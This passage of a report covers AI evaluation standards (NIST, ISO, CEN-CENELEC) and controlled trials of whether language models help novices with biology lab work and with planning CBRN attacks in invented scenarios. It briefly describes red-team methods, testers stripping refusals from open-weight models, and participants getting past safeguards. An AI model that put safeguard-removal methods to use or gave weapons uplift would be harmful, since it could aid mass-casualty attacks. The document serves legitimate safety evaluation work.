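Before training, the developer should also write threat profiles. Each one identifies who might misuse the model, all the tasks they would have to complete, which of those tasks the model could help with, and the resulting harm. Listing all the tasks matters because a model that helps with one may make little difference if the attacker still can't do the others. The developer then estimates how likely and how severe the harm is, compared with what the attacker could do using existing tools.

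NIST recommends that developers begin pre-release testing with cheap automated tests, mainly to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability. If the results are worrying or unclear, the developer moves on to slower, more precise tests. NIST also asks developers to try thoroughly to elicit the model's abilities and, when interpreting the results, to allow for attackers who could put in more effort than the testers did.

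When a red team can't attempt the real harm, NIST recommends a stand-in task that is at least as easy. If a capable team fails at an easier task, an attacker would probably fail at the real one too, but failure at a harder task proves little. NIST also suggests making the stand-in easier still, for instance by dividing it into steps, when the team has less time or expertise than an attacker would.

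NIST acknowledges in the draft that results may not carry over to real situations, that few techniques exist for judging safeguards under realistic conditions, and that developers may lack access to people who understand the weapons concerned. The draft doesn't set an acceptable level of risk.

### Making benchmark scores comparable

A benchmark score depends on choices that readers rarely see. On a multiple-choice test, the tester can compare the probabilities the model assigns to the options, or have the model write an answer and grade that. Raza and colleagues point out that the same model can get different scores from the two methods. If two developers used different methods, a regulator could not attribute a difference in their scores to the models alone.

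NIST's AI 800-2 is an initial draft of guidance on automated benchmark evaluations of language models. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation took comments until 31 March 2026 and wants voluntary practices that make evaluations more valid, transparent and reproducible (NIST, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*). A group of civil rights organisations praised that aim in its *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026).

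Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) drew on its researchers' work on the reliability of AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. An average score can hide unreliability. Suppose two agents each succeed in 80% of attempts at 100 tasks. The first always completes the same 80 tasks, while the second has an 80% chance of completing any task on each attempt. If both try every task five times, the first succeeds all five times on 80 tasks, but the second does so on only about 33 (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

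NIST has also published AI 800-3, on the statistics of benchmark results. It distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on all questions of that kind. If a model answers 160 of 200 questions correctly, its accuracy on similar questions is 80%, give or take about 5.5 points. A tester who asks each question ten times gets 2,000 answers and might wrongly report a margin of 1.8 points. But there are still only 200 different questions, and if the model gives the same answers every time, the repetition adds no information. NIST's method estimates how hard each question is, which separates the uncertainty due to the choice of questions from the uncertainty due to variation in the model's answers. On 22 leading models and three benchmarks, it often measured the uncertainty more precisely than current techniques do.

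According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, NIST has started a programme that tests models on data their developers haven't seen, to keep test questions out of training data. The programme begins with models that process images as well as text.

This work is most advanced for the least expensive kind of test. The guidance that the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published in July excludes red-teaming, tests of safeguards and the interpretation of results, which are the parts of an evaluation that depend most on the tester's judgement.

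### The generative AI profile and ISO's standards

NIST's AI 600-1, finalized in July 2024, applies the agency's general AI framework to generative models. It lists twelve risks, including information about weapons, made-up answers, harmful bias and environmental impact, and suggests actions for each. Developers can use the list to find risks they have overlooked, but the document sets no minimum scores.

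ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a management standard for any organisation that develops or uses AI. The organisation must have an AI policy, assess the risks of its AI and the effects on people, audit itself and keep improving. An outside certifier can confirm that it meets these requirements. The certificate covers the organisation's management of AI, so it doesn't show that a particular model passed a test.

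The EU didn't adopt ISO/IEC 42001 as its own standard for the AI Act. Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* reports that the AI Office indicated in May 2024 that ISO/IEC 42001 wasn't fully aligned with the Act's final text. A likely reason is that ISO/IEC 42001 helps an organisation pursue its own objectives, whereas the Act protects other people's health, safety and rights.

ISO and IEC offer less guidance on testing language models. ISO/IEC TS 4213, from 2022, explains how to measure the performance of software that sorts things into categories. That would suit a tool that labels CVs as qualified or unqualified, but not one that writes free text. The newer ISO/IEC 42119 series covers AI testing more generally. It began with an overview, and the committee has been working on parts about red-teaming and the quality of systems that answer written prompts with text.

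### The European standards for the AI Act

The Commission first asked CEN and CENELEC for AI standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025, according to a timeline from the Council of the EU. The AI Act wasn't published until July 2024, so the committee spent its first year writing standards for a law that was still changing. The Commission issued a new request in 2025 and moved the deadline to August 2026, the month when the high-risk rules were originally due to apply. The timeline projected that the standards would be delivered in the second half of 2026.

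The committee also had to write its own management standard after ISO/IEC 42001 proved unsuitable. It had to turn phrases such as "appropriate level of accuracy" into instructions that work for hiring tools, exam software and border control. The field had little settled practice to copy.

CEN and CENELEC took emergency measures in October 2025. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that if the public consultation on a draft, called the enquiry, has a positive outcome, the bodies skip the final vote and deal with the comments in the next version. This saves months, but a company could gain a legal presumption of conformity by following a standard with known flaws that have not yet been corrected.

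The first result is EN 18286, a standard for the quality management systems that Article 17 requires providers to have. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and the Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. It appears to be the only AI Act standard cited there so far.

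For the small firm with the hiring tool, EN 18286 changes only one part of the conformity assessment, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says the standard "changes everything". The firm now has an approved template for its quality management system, but still no guidance on whether a ratio of 0.70 passes. The template's legal effect may also be open to argument, because the Commission's request describes the presumption of conformity as covering Articles 9 to 15, and quality management is in Article 17. Smith, writing before the standard was adopted, expected only that it would "hopefully" bring a presumption.

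The standard on risk management matters more for testing, because Article 9 contains the duty to test. Its draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), went out for enquiry in May, together with a draft on logging, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). According to a fact sheet on Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, the same committee has published 18 standards and has 35 under development. The figure of 18 overstates the committee's progress, because it includes background reports and a standard on the skills of AI ethicists.

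| Document | Mainly about | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-1, misuse | Process, with advice on tests | Second draft, January 2025 |
| NIST AI 800-2, benchmarks | Measurement | First draft; comments closed March 2026 |
| NIST AI 800-3, statistics | Measurement | Published |
| NIST AI 600-1, generative AI | Process | Final since July 2024 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Process | Published; not harmonised with the AI Act |
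| ISO/IEC 42119, testing AI | Measurement | Partly published |
| EN 18286, quality management | Process | Cited in the Official Journal |
| prEN 18228, risk management | Process | Draft, out for enquiry in May 2026 |

Because a cited standard has legal effects, it matters who writes it. In November the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more transparency in how the standards bodies develop AI standards, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The Commission had proposed reforms a month earlier. EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) reports that they are meant to make standard-setting faster and give smaller companies more of a say. Doing both may be hard because wider consultation usually takes longer.

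### Apertus 1.5 and its table of risks

Apertus 1.5, a pair of open models that Swiss public institutions released in October 2026, shows how a developer can use such documents. In *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) list the risks in AI 600-1 next to those in a taxonomy from MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks. They mark how far they evaluated each risk.

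They probably did this voluntarily. The larger model has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 17 trillion tokens. Its training took about 7 × 10^24 operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. That is just below the EU's threshold for systemic risk and far below the one in the US state laws.

Nine of the table's 17 rows are marked as evaluated, four as partially evaluated and one as not completed. The developers describe two others as mitigated by design and refer to another section for the last. Rows with the same mark can be based on very different evidence.

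| Risk | Mark | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons | Evaluated | Testers' attempts to get help from the model, with and without its refusals |
| Harmful bias | Evaluated | Two public benchmarks |
| Value chain | Evaluated | A statement that all components are openly available |
| Suicide and self-harm | Partially evaluated | One benchmark that partly covers the subject |
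| Relations between people and AI | Not completed | None; the benchmark wasn't ready in time |
| Data privacy | Mitigated by design | Filtered training data and a training method that limits memorisation |

A regulator could learn from the table which subjects the developers had looked at and where they admit to gaps, but not whether the model had passed, because "evaluated" means only that someone did an evaluation.

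The row on weapons is the most likely to mislead. In an appendix, Xu and colleagues say their threat model is a moderately skilled person working at home. They exclude the production of biological and nuclear weapons because such a person couldn't easily get the necessary equipment or components, and they add that testing for it matters more for frontier models. That may be fair for a medium-sized model, but a regulator who read only the table would think that biological weapons had been covered. The developers also gave early access to Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss government's institute for protection against such weapons, but its findings aren't in the table or the appendix.

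Another appendix reports a score that the table omits. The larger model got 57% on WMDP, the multiple-choice benchmark of knowledge relevant to weapons, where guessing would give 25%. That is too high to rule out relevant knowledge. The developers also count WMDP like any other test in their average over 37 benchmarks, so a model that knew more about weapons would get a slightly higher average.

Some of the testing was better than a table can show. Anyone can download the model and strip out its refusals, so the testers did this themselves and examined the result, as NIST also suggests in its draft. They reported that the altered model's answers about weapons added nothing to what was already on the web. They also tested the model in five languages and found that it reliably warned users about harmful health advice in all but Serbian.

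The developers released the model anyway, partly because it did better than other common open models. NIST's draft also focuses on the additional risk from a new model, so the comparison is reasonable. But if every developer compares its model with those already available, none will ever hold back a release because of a fault that all the models share.

A regulator could rerun the public benchmarks, since the developers have released the models and their evaluation code. It couldn't repeat the manual tests from the appendix, because the appendix doesn't give the number of attempts. Its best next step would be to ask for the full manual evaluation report, which the developers used when they decided whether to release the model.

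### Paperwork, delay and comparison

Critics often object that standards certify paperwork. A company could hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, follow its own procedures and still release a model that failed every safety test, as long as the responsible manager had accepted the risk. EN 18286, the only AI standard with legal force in the EU, has a similar weakness.

Standards also arrive late. More than three years passed between the Commission's first request and the first citation in the Official Journal, during which the leading developers replaced their models many times.

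Supporters reply that without shared methods, nobody can compare results. If two developers report that their models are "safe" on biology, a regulator needs to know whether they used similar questions, put similar effort into elicitation and counted refusals in the same way. The Apertus example shows that a common list of risks isn't enough for this. Seven of the 17 rows have an entry from only one of the two frameworks, so even the list depends on which framework a developer picks. Another developer could also earn the same marks with much weaker tests.

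Raza and colleagues propose converting different test results into a common scale from 0 to 4, with a few results that override the rest. An agent that takes unsafe actions in at least 20% of cases would get 0 for safety, however well it did on other tests. This is close to a performance standard, and it would stop a developer from hiding a serious failure in an average. But the researchers haven't yet tested the framework in practice, and an agent that acts unsafely 19% of the time would not trigger the override.

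The objection about delay applies mostly to lists of benchmarks and to pass marks, which need frequent revision. Measurement methods stay valid for longer. The formula for the uncertainty in a shortlisting ratio will be the same for next year's models, as will the reason for making a stand-in task at least as easy as the real one. Standards bodies could therefore do the most good by finishing the documents on measurement first and leaving pass marks to regulators who can change them within months. So far, the European bodies have finished the document on management, but not those on measurement.

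## Trials of whether models help novices in biology

Technical guidance is most developed for benchmarks, which test a model by itself, but the rules on biological risk are mostly about what a person could do with the model's help. Three studies published between December 2025 and February 2026 measured that help directly by giving some beginners a model and others only the internet. The beginners with models did far better on tasks done at a computer, but any benefit in laboratory work was much harder to detect.

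### What the Virology Capabilities Test measures

The Virology Capabilities Test, a 2025 benchmark, consists of questions about practical problems in virology, such as why an experiment went wrong. According to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), each question comes with 4 to 10 statements, and the test-taker must identify all the true ones. Random guessing would succeed one time in 16 with four statements and one time in 1,024 with ten. Experts, who had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use anything except language models and colleagues, scored 22% on average.

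Models overtook experts on biology questions early in 2025. OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of virologists on questions from their own specialities, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. The leading models now beat experts on most biology benchmarks, so developers can no longer cite low scores as reassurance. But high scores don't establish that a model helps novices.

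One reason is that experts write the questions, including the relevant details and using the right technical terms. A beginner may not know which details matter or notice that an answer is wrong. The test doesn't require anyone to carry out the advice, and it doesn't compare the model with an internet search, which might have produced the same advice. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) introduces a review of how far such measurements are from an estimate of real-world risk.

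Better benchmarks can partly close this gap. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 tasks based on raw data from routine experiments, because existing tests often use charts and images selected for scientific papers. But the benchmark still tests the model without a novice using it.

### Novices at a computer

Zhang and colleagues had beginners work through eight sets of biology tasks, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Some had only the internet, while others could also use several leading models from mid-2025 and compare their answers. The paper's main result was that beginners with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87).

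That figure is an odds ratio, so it overstates the change in accuracy. Accuracy rose about three and a half times, from about 5% to just over 17%. The odds of a right answer, which are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, rose roughly fourfold, from about 0.05 (5 to 95) to about 0.21 (17 to 83). *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, repeats the claim of "4.16 times more accurate" without this distinction. The improvement is still large, and the interval is well above 1.

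On the Virology Capabilities Test, beginners scored 5% with the internet and 28% with models, while experts scored 22%. Beginners with models beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. The exception was a molecular biology test, on which experts scored 33% and beginners with models scored 25%. A score of 28% doesn't show expertise in virology, because the beginners could have copied answers they didn't understand, and the task would not have detected this.

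The models often scored higher alone than beginners did when using them. On the same molecular biology test, the best model alone scored 49%, nearly twice the score of the people using models. Participants apparently rejected or overlooked good advice. About 83% tried to check the models' answers. Checking is normally sensible, but a beginner who checks a strong model may replace a right answer with a wrong one. The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard general exam on which people using models scored higher than every model alone.

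Ten people without a science background did all the question-and-answer benchmarks over two months, alternating between the two conditions. Another 47, who had scientific training and could program, did the longer computing tasks, usually one each. Some participants had experience evaluating models or writing prompts. With so few people, a couple of unusually skilled users could have influenced the result, however many questions they answered.

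On one of the eight task sets, models didn't raise the average score, which was 58% without them and 53% with them. The researchers had given the key scientific paper to the participants but not to the models, and had accidentally left out part of the instructions. The result is therefore weak evidence that models don't help with such work, although it does suggest that they help less once a person has the right document.

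Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants with models gave no indication of difficulty in getting past safeguards, and conclude that safeguards hardly reduce misuse. That goes further than the evidence, because participants were answering test questions, many of which a student might ask, and those who mentioned no difficulty may not have defeated any safeguards.

### Novices in a laboratory

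In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether such help carries over to physical work. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, attempted five tasks that together stand in for the work of making a virus. Participants worked alone with low-risk materials for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no protocols, and had to work out which methods and materials to use.

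The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and leading models, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous answers, so the trial tested capability, not safeguards. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models beforehand. The staff who graded the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

The team's preregistered main outcome was the share of people who completed all three core tasks. Four people with models and five without completed all three. The table combines this main result with the rates for single tasks in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial.

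| Task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring out small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring genetic material (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The clearest benefit was in growing cells. People with models succeeded about six days earlier and with fewer attempts. The difference in success rates just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (P = 0.059), but meets it when the analysis includes only the 128 people who attended nearly every session (P = 0.025). This suggests an effect. However, the significant result comes from one of several tasks and one of two analyses, so a chance result is more likely than the P value suggests.

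Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into 22 steps, and the group with models had the higher completion rate on 21 of them. They estimate a probability of 81% to 96%, depending on the task, that models helped people get further. The results for the steps depend on each other, because anyone who reaches a late step has already completed the earlier ones. A group that merely started more tasks would therefore be ahead at most later steps. Starting still matters, since a person who gets halfway in eight weeks may finish in sixteen.

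Four people in one group and five in the other completed the full sequence. Only about two in each group would have done so if success at assembling DNA were unrelated to success at producing the virus. The same few capable people probably succeeded at task after task. If so, the main result depends heavily on how many of them were randomly assigned to each group.

### What nine successes can establish

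The risk ratio is the success rate with models divided by the rate without them. Here it is (4/77) ÷ (5/76), or 0.0519 ÷ 0.0658, which is 0.79. Taken alone, this ratio means people with models were about a fifth less likely to finish.

The ratio of 0.79 is very uncertain. By the method used for the hiring tool's shortlisting ratio, the standard error of its logarithm is the square root of (1/4 − 1/77 + 1/5 − 1/76), or about 0.65. Nearly all of that comes from the fractions 1/4 and 1/5, so precision depends much more on how many people finished than on how many took part. The resulting 95% interval is 0.22 to 2.83. Hong and colleagues used a method better suited to small counts and got 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with models cutting the success rate to a quarter or more than doubling it. Two more successes in the model group would have raised the ratio to 1.18.

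Nine people finished, four in the model group and five in the internet group. The paper's P value of 0.759 means that if models made no difference and chance alone determined which group those nine were in, four or more would be in the model group about 76% of the time. With five successes in the internet group, the model group would have needed 13 for a significant result, about two and a half times the internet group's rate. The trial would therefore miss most smaller effects.

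The number of participants needed to detect a doubling follows from a standard formula. Let p₁ be the success rate without models and p₂ the rate with them. For a one-sided 5% test with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists, the number of people in each group is about:

(1.645 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The value 1.645 comes from the 5% significance level and 0.842 from the 80% power. With p₁ = 0.066 and p₂ = 0.132, the formula gives 6.18 × 0.176 ÷ 0.00436, or about 250 people per group. The trial's groups had 76 and 77 people. The exact test that Hong and colleagues used is slightly stricter and would need about 280 per group. The next table applies the same formula to other effects.

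| True effect of models | Success rate with models | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1.42 times | 9.4% | About 1,180 |
| Double | 13.2% | About 250 |
| Triple | 19.8% | About 80 |
| Quadruple | 26.4% | About 40 |

So the trial was about the right size to detect a tripling. The team had expected success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, for which about 75 people per group would have given 90% power, but the tasks turned out to be much harder. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2, which at the observed success rates is slightly less than a doubling.

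As with the invented trial in the audit example, a finding of "no significant difference" therefore does not rule out uplift. A trial passes only if its whole interval is below a limit set in advance. This trial's interval ends at 2.62, so it passes if the limit is a tripling but fails if the limit is a doubling, even though the group with models did slightly worse.

Whether a limit is set in percentage points or as a ratio can matter as much as its size. In percentage points, the result is a fall of 1.4, with an interval of about −10 to +7. The trial would meet a rule that caps the gain at 10 points but fail one that forbids a doubling. A ratio seems the better choice for a rare and catastrophic harm, because going from 1 capable person in 1,000 to 2 adds only a tenth of a point but doubles the number of capable people.

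### The pooled estimate of 1.4

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. It allows for differences in task difficulty and individual skill, so each success or failure adds some information about the average effect. The estimate is that language models multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. (The interval for the main result has the same upper end but was calculated separately.) The probability that the effect is positive is 85.5%.

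This estimate uses far more of the data than a comparison of the nine successes does, and it's probably the best single summary of the trial. But the researchers chose the analysis after the trial, when they knew that few people had finished, which weakens it. The estimate also describes a typical single task; for the three core tasks together, the same statistical model gives 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35.

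A modest benefit therefore seems more likely than none, and an effect much above 2.6 times seems unlikely for these people, models and tasks. The abstract's statement that models "did not substantially increase" completion fairly describes the observed results, but those results do not rule out a doubling.

### The Los Alamos pilot

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, December 2025) reports a much smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a common, harmless procedure over three days. Five had the internet and OpenAI's o1 model, and five had only the internet. Three people with the model and one without it finished on the first attempt.

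Everyone who failed could try again, and one more person in each group then succeeded, bringing the totals to four of five with the model and two of five without. The paper gives the second figure as three of five, which doesn't match its account of the attempts. With only ten people, this discrepancy matters little for the statistics. If the model had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least as large as four against two about 26% of the time.

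A bigger problem is that experts helped participants who got stuck. The researchers wanted everyone to get as far as possible so that they could observe each stage, which is reasonable in a pilot. But the help makes the success rates hard to interpret, because some of it went to participants who were supposed to have only the internet.

Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that uplift studies shouldn't aim for statistical significance, because people differ too much and samples will always be small. They prefer detailed records of where people fail and why. For example, they found that an earlier version of ChatGPT, which could process images and speak, repeatedly gave volunteers instructions to press a red button on equipment that had none. Such records help a developer decide which safeguards to build. They are less useful to a regulator deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold,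 because that decision requires at least a rough estimate of the uplift's size.

They also recommend tasks that almost nobody can finish without a model, so that any uplift is easy to see. The larger trial came close to this, with a 6.6% success rate in the internet group. A jump from almost no successes to one in four would have been easy to notice, but a modest effect on such a hard task produces only a handful of extra successes. A trial that needs to measure modest effects should include some tasks that about half the participants can complete. Growing cells turned out to be such a task.

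### Explaining the gap between the computer and the laboratory

Imprecision in the laboratory trial doesn't fully explain the gap between its result and the computer-based one. If models had multiplied the odds of completing the core tasks by 4.16, as they did the odds of answering correctly at a computer, about 17 of the 77 people would have completed them instead of four.

Both trials used OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, among others, so the age of the models can't explain the difference in results either. Newer models became available during the laboratory trial, but only in its last weeks.

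The most obvious explanation is that laboratory work depends partly on manual skill, a kind of tacit knowledge that people gain through practice and can't easily get from a text. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because videos show how to do the physical steps. Over the eight weeks, participants with models came to see them as less helpful, while those without became more convinced that models would have helped.

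But manual skill explains less than it first seemed to. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a study for the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, re-examines the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks, focusing on DNA assembly. Before starting bench work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied set, a task that required only a computer.

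The original paper counted 56 people in the model group as having requested the right materials. Only 12 of them (21%) succeeded, which suggests that most failed during the lab work. The reanalysis found that many had requested both right and wrong materials, then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used both the right materials and a suitable method in their last attempt. Among those 29, the success rate for the lab work could be as high as 41%.

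That figure may overstate how well beginners do in general, since the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful workers. The figures cover only the group with models, so they explain why people failed but don't measure what the models added to an internet search. Even so, much of the apparent clumsiness came from bad advice. Models often gave participants wrong DNA sequences and materials, which beginners would have had trouble noticing.

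Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, go further and warn biosecurity professionals against relying on inexperience as protection. They argue that the simplest kinds of misuse need only basic laboratory skills. They base this more on their team's professional experience than on a trial, but the results for growing cells offer some support. Researchers had expected that task to be hard without a teacher, yet 55% of the beginners with only the internet managed it. But more than 90% of both groups failed to complete the core sequence, so inexperience was still a serious obstacle over eight weeks.

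Another plausible explanation is that participants used the models poorly. In the computer trial, models often did better alone than when beginners used them. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the people with models never uploaded a picture, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped the model find the fault. More practice and better tools could therefore increase uplift even if the models stayed the same.

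The laboratory data give this explanation little direct support. People who used the models more didn't do significantly better at growing cells, and neither did those who uploaded more pictures. But people chose how much to use the models, and those who were struggling may have asked more questions, which would hide a benefit. The right way to use a model also depends on how reliable it is. In the computer trial, people who deferred more to the models tended to score higher, whereas deferring to wrong advice about DNA would have guaranteed failure.

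The choice of tasks also matters, and the division between computer and laboratory work does not fully explain the results. The largest gain in the computer trial was on a programming task about DNA fragments, where the average score rose from 17% to 78%. In the laboratory trial, choosing DNA pieces was among the tasks that models handled worst. The programming participants had scientific training and could code, so they may have given the models clearer problems and checked the output with software. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* likewise suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than complete beginners, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers.

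The trials also counted success differently. Participants in the computer trials earned credit for each right answer, but the main laboratory measure required people to complete three difficult tasks, and one mistake could ruin a week's work. On measures that gave credit for partial progress, people using models tended to do better in the laboratory too. The most convincing explanation is probably that models gave useful help with individual steps but made mistakes at a few critical ones, and their users couldn't tell which advice was wrong.

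### What the trials can't show about current models

All three trials used models from mid-2025 or earlier, which developers have since replaced several times. The reanalysis by Rodriguez and colleagues is the closest thing to an update. They found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back, and that newer models handle badly written questions better. They expect a new trial could find more uplift.

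That prediction is reasonable but untested. If a model stops giving bad advice about DNA, beginners may still fail at the next step. If every participant had chosen the right pieces and the 41% rate at the bench had held, the success rate for assembling DNA would have risen considerably, but participants would still have had to complete the other two core tasks. Multiplying the 2025 estimate of 1.42 by the improvement in benchmark scores since then wouldn't give a reliable figure either, because the 2025 results showed that benchmark scores are only loosely related to laboratory success.

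Tests of newer models working alone don't show whether models help novices either. Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-6.2 Astra worked through a simulated laboratory workflow with harmless organisms. The test helps judge how far a model could direct automated equipment, but a simulation can't show whether a beginner would follow the model's instructions correctly.

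Expert forecasts are a poor substitute for a new trial. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions) before the laboratory results were known. The median forecast was that 12% of novices would succeed without models and 27% with them. The actual rates were 6.6% without models and 5.2% with them. Virologists were furthest off, with forecasts of 30% and 40%.

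After learning the results, the forecasters predicted a success rate with models of 7% if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Both forecasts were close to the result they had just seen, and most of the forecasters had been wrong the first time. A trial of the same size could barely distinguish the median forecast for 2026 from no effect.

### Using such trials in regulation

The survey by Parry and colleagues gives some idea of how much a trial result should matter. It asked about the chance in 2028 of a human-caused outbreak, accidental or deliberate, that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3% before the trial results and 0.2% after. If a future trial found success rates of 25% with models and 5% without, the median would rise to 0.7%. Respondents expected a fivefold increase in success to roughly double the risk, presumably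 because an attacker needs more than laboratory skill.

A repeat with about 76 people per group would very likely detect that fivefold uplift but would probably miss a twofold one.

The laboratory trial was also easier than a real attempt in some ways and harder in others. Participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and the researchers had simplified some tasks, so real success rates could be lower. But participants couldn't study at home, ask anyone for help, or continue past eight weeks, and a determined attacker would face none of those limits. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case. Trials of beginners also can't measure how much models help specialists, a risk that the EU Code of Practice covers as well. Attack-planning studies measure a different ability.

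Time is a practical obstacle to these trials. According to METR's account, written by a member of the trial team, the study took four people more than a year to prepare and run. Developers launched four leading models while it was under way, and they often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. The EU Code doesn't require such trials, so a developer short of time can choose a quicker method.

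METR proposes running such trials about twice a year, separately from any company's release decisions. Developers would keep using quick benchmarks for each new model, and the trials would show whether those benchmarks were still informative. Finding people who can safely run a laboratory full of beginners for two months is a bigger barrier than cost. The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million to create the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another biology benchmark.

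AI companies could jointly fund the trials, or government institutes could run them. The Frontier Model Forum, a body set up by leading AI developers, helped fund the existing trial and had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. The funders had no authority over the design, but a regular programme that regulators rely on would need firmer separation from its funders.

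Twice-yearly trials would work only for models that a developer can still restrict after release. A developer would need the evidence before releasing a model with downloadable weights. METR also advises developers to build strong filters before a trial shows that they are needed, because good filters take months to develop.

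## A planning trial across chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats

The biology trials tested whether novices could answer questions or finish laboratory tasks. An attacker also needs a plan. In July 2026, Amazon and an outside firm, Nemesys Insights, published a study of whether a language model helps non-experts write one (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*). In the study, 527 people planned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) attacks in invented scenarios, with or without an unreleased model. Amazon used the results to decide what to fix before release.

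### From a phrase to a test

Amazon's safety framework, like those of other developers, describes a dangerous model in words. In Amazon's description, the model gives interactive instruction to a "non-subject matter expert," who can then "reliably produce and deploy" a CBRN weapon. Gupta and colleagues turned this wording into pass/fail criteria for a trial.

For chemical, biological and radiological threats, a non-expert is someone who has passed at least one relevant college course but hasn't completed a major or minor in the field. For nuclear threats, a non-expert can have taken up to two courses in nuclear science, or none. Gupta and colleagues exclude complete beginners because they couldn't act on the model's advice, and trained people because they are already capable. The second reason is weaker, since a model might make a trained person more dangerous too.

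To meet the criteria, a plan must also aim to cause at least 100 casualties and cover the main stages of an attack, from obtaining materials to delivery and avoiding detection. The nuclear exercise covered only obtaining and moving material, so it has no casualty estimate.

"Material" uplift has the most precise definition. Experts score each stage of a plan for accuracy, completeness and chance of success, among other things, and score the whole plan for its chances of delivering the weapon and causing mass casualties. Uplift is material if any one of these scores rises by at least 10% of its scale, and by a statistically significant amount, both for plans written from scratch and for revised plans.

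The study adds three criteria to this one. In at least 10% of cases, experts must rate the model's instruction as equal to that of an experienced teacher with a PhD. More than 70% of the assisted plans must involve at least one piece of technical instruction from the model. The experts' average estimates of success must exceed limits based on past attacks. The study finds uplift overall only if the model meets all four criteria.

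The criterion on technical instruction is very easy to meet. Software checks whether an answer contains one word such as "steps" and one such as "gram", so a bread recipe could qualify. The model scored 96% or more for every kind of threat.

### Three groups and two kinds of help

On the first day, participants had six hours to write a plan. One group had the model from the start, and the other two had only ordinary internet search. One of those two groups spent four hours on a second day revising its plans with the model. Each group had 35 to 49 people for each kind of threat.

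This design lets Gupta and colleagues estimate how much the model helps people create a plan, which they call generative uplift, and how much it helps them improve one, which they call revisionist uplift. For generative uplift, they compare the plans of people who had the model from the start with all the first-day plans written without it, using a Wilcoxon rank-sum test to check whether the assisted plans tend to score higher. For revisionist uplift, they compare each person's second-day score with their first-day score, using a signed-rank test.

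The comparison for revised plans has a serious flaw. People who revised their plans had both the model and four extra hours, and nobody revised for four hours without the model. Any improvement could therefore come partly from the extra time or a second look. The group that went home after the first day could have returned to revise with only the internet, which would have provided the missing comparison.

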